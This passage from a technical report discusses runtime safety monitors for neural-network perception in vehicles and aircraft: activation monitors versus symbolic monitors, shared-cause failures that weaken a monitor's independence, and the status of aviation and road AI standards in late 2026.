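| The monitor is correct | the code follows its rule and has no runtime errors | miss and false-alarm rates, if the rule comes from data |
| The monitor is independent | the network's software cannot change the monitor's memory | shared causes of failure, such as a dirty lens |
| The monitor meets its deadline | a bound on the running time of the compiled program | delays in the real sensors, switch and brakes |
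| The fallback works | it keeps every recoverable state safe in the model | it does so on the real vehicle, including with worn parts |

In the braking example, a proof covers the stopping calculation, but the figure of 5 m/s² has to come from tests on real roads. For an activation monitor, the tests need labelled data collected separately. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that the correct answer is not available while the system runs.

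The monitor's independence from the network is easy to overestimate. Suppose the monitor missed 5 per cent of dangerous errors in tests with clean lenses. In service, a dirty lens causes 10 per cent of dangerous errors, and the monitor misses all of these because it uses the same camera. It then misses 14.5 per cent overall, so the harm from misses in the risk sum rises from 5 to 14.5. An activation monitor is especially vulnerable to shared failures because its only input is what the network has computed. The architecture of He and colleagues reduces this problem by giving the monitor separate data, such as readings from redundant sensors.

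The safety argument should keep different kinds of evidence separate. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* warns against merging proofs, statistics and simulation results into one confidence score. Keeping them separate lets the team see which claims relied on the old sensor when a new one is fitted.

### Monitoring objects instead of activations

The same research agenda, published in 2026, proposes that monitors check explicit symbolic states instead of activations. A symbolic state describes the scene as objects and relations between them, such as "pedestrian, 30 m ahead, in the car's path". The monitor could then enforce the rule that the car must be able to stop before reaching any pedestrian in its path.

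An alarm from such a monitor is much easier to understand, because it identifies the pedestrian and the broken rule. An engineer can trace the rule to a safety requirement, and an operator can see why the fallback took over. Each entry should also include its uncertainty, its units and the period for which it is valid. If the perception software can't classify an object, it should report the object as "unknown".

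The weakness is that a neural network usually produces the description. If the network overlooks a pedestrian, the list contains no pedestrian, so the rule holds for everyone on the list and the monitor accepts. The agenda acknowledges this gap.

Symbolic rules are the better choice for checking how the car responds to objects it has detected, but a second check is needed for objects it has missed. A radar detection with no matching entry in the object list would be strong evidence of a missed object, because radar doesn't depend on the camera. An activation monitor could also help if the image was unusual, but it may miss an ordinary-looking pedestrian for the same reason the network did. The agenda's case for symbolic monitoring is based on principle, so a team would still have to measure how the two approaches compare on its own system.

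### What the rules say in late 2026

Aviation has established rules for conventional software and runtime assurance, but its rules for machine learning are still drafts.

| Document | Subject | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | airborne software, with formal proofs as evidence | published in 2011 |
| ASTM F3269 | runtime assurance for aircraft | published, with an edition from 2021 |
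| ED-324 / ARP6983 | machine learning in aviation equipment | draft |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | trustworthiness of AI in aviation | proposed, comments closed |
| EASA's AI concept paper, Issue 03 | technical guidance, including advanced automation | proposed, comments closed |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI safety in road vehicles | published in 2024 |

DO-178C requires more evidence when a software failure would have more severe consequences. Its supplement DO-333 allows formal proofs to replace some of the tests, but an analysis counts as formal only if it is sound. A proof by an analyser such as Astrée can therefore contribute to certification. DO-178C is hard to apply to neural networks because it requires engineers to derive the code from written requirements. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls the existing standards insufficient for AI-based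 systems because developers of these systems start from data instead of requirements.

ASTM F3269 partly avoids this problem. It defines a runtime assurance architecture similar to Simplex, in which much of the safety argument can rest on the monitor, the switch and the fallback, all of which can be conventional software. He et al. took their design from this standard but left a version suitable for certification to future work. An activation monitor fits this argument less well because its limits come from training data, even though its code is conventional.

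ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983, is meant to cover machine learning directly. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the joint committee, lists it as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, should follow by June 2027. A team that starts now can use the draft to plan its evidence but can't claim compliance with a finished standard.

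The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on both rules and guidance. Its notice of proposed amendment NPA 2025-07 sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

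EASA (2026) extended its concept paper to advanced automation in Proposed Issue 03, which was open for comment until 12 August. The responsible person may be far away or absent in such operations, so asking a person can't be the only response to an alarm.

ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on AI safety in road vehicles, alongside the existing standards for faults in electronics and for hazards that arise without a fault. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement among ISO members than a full international standard.
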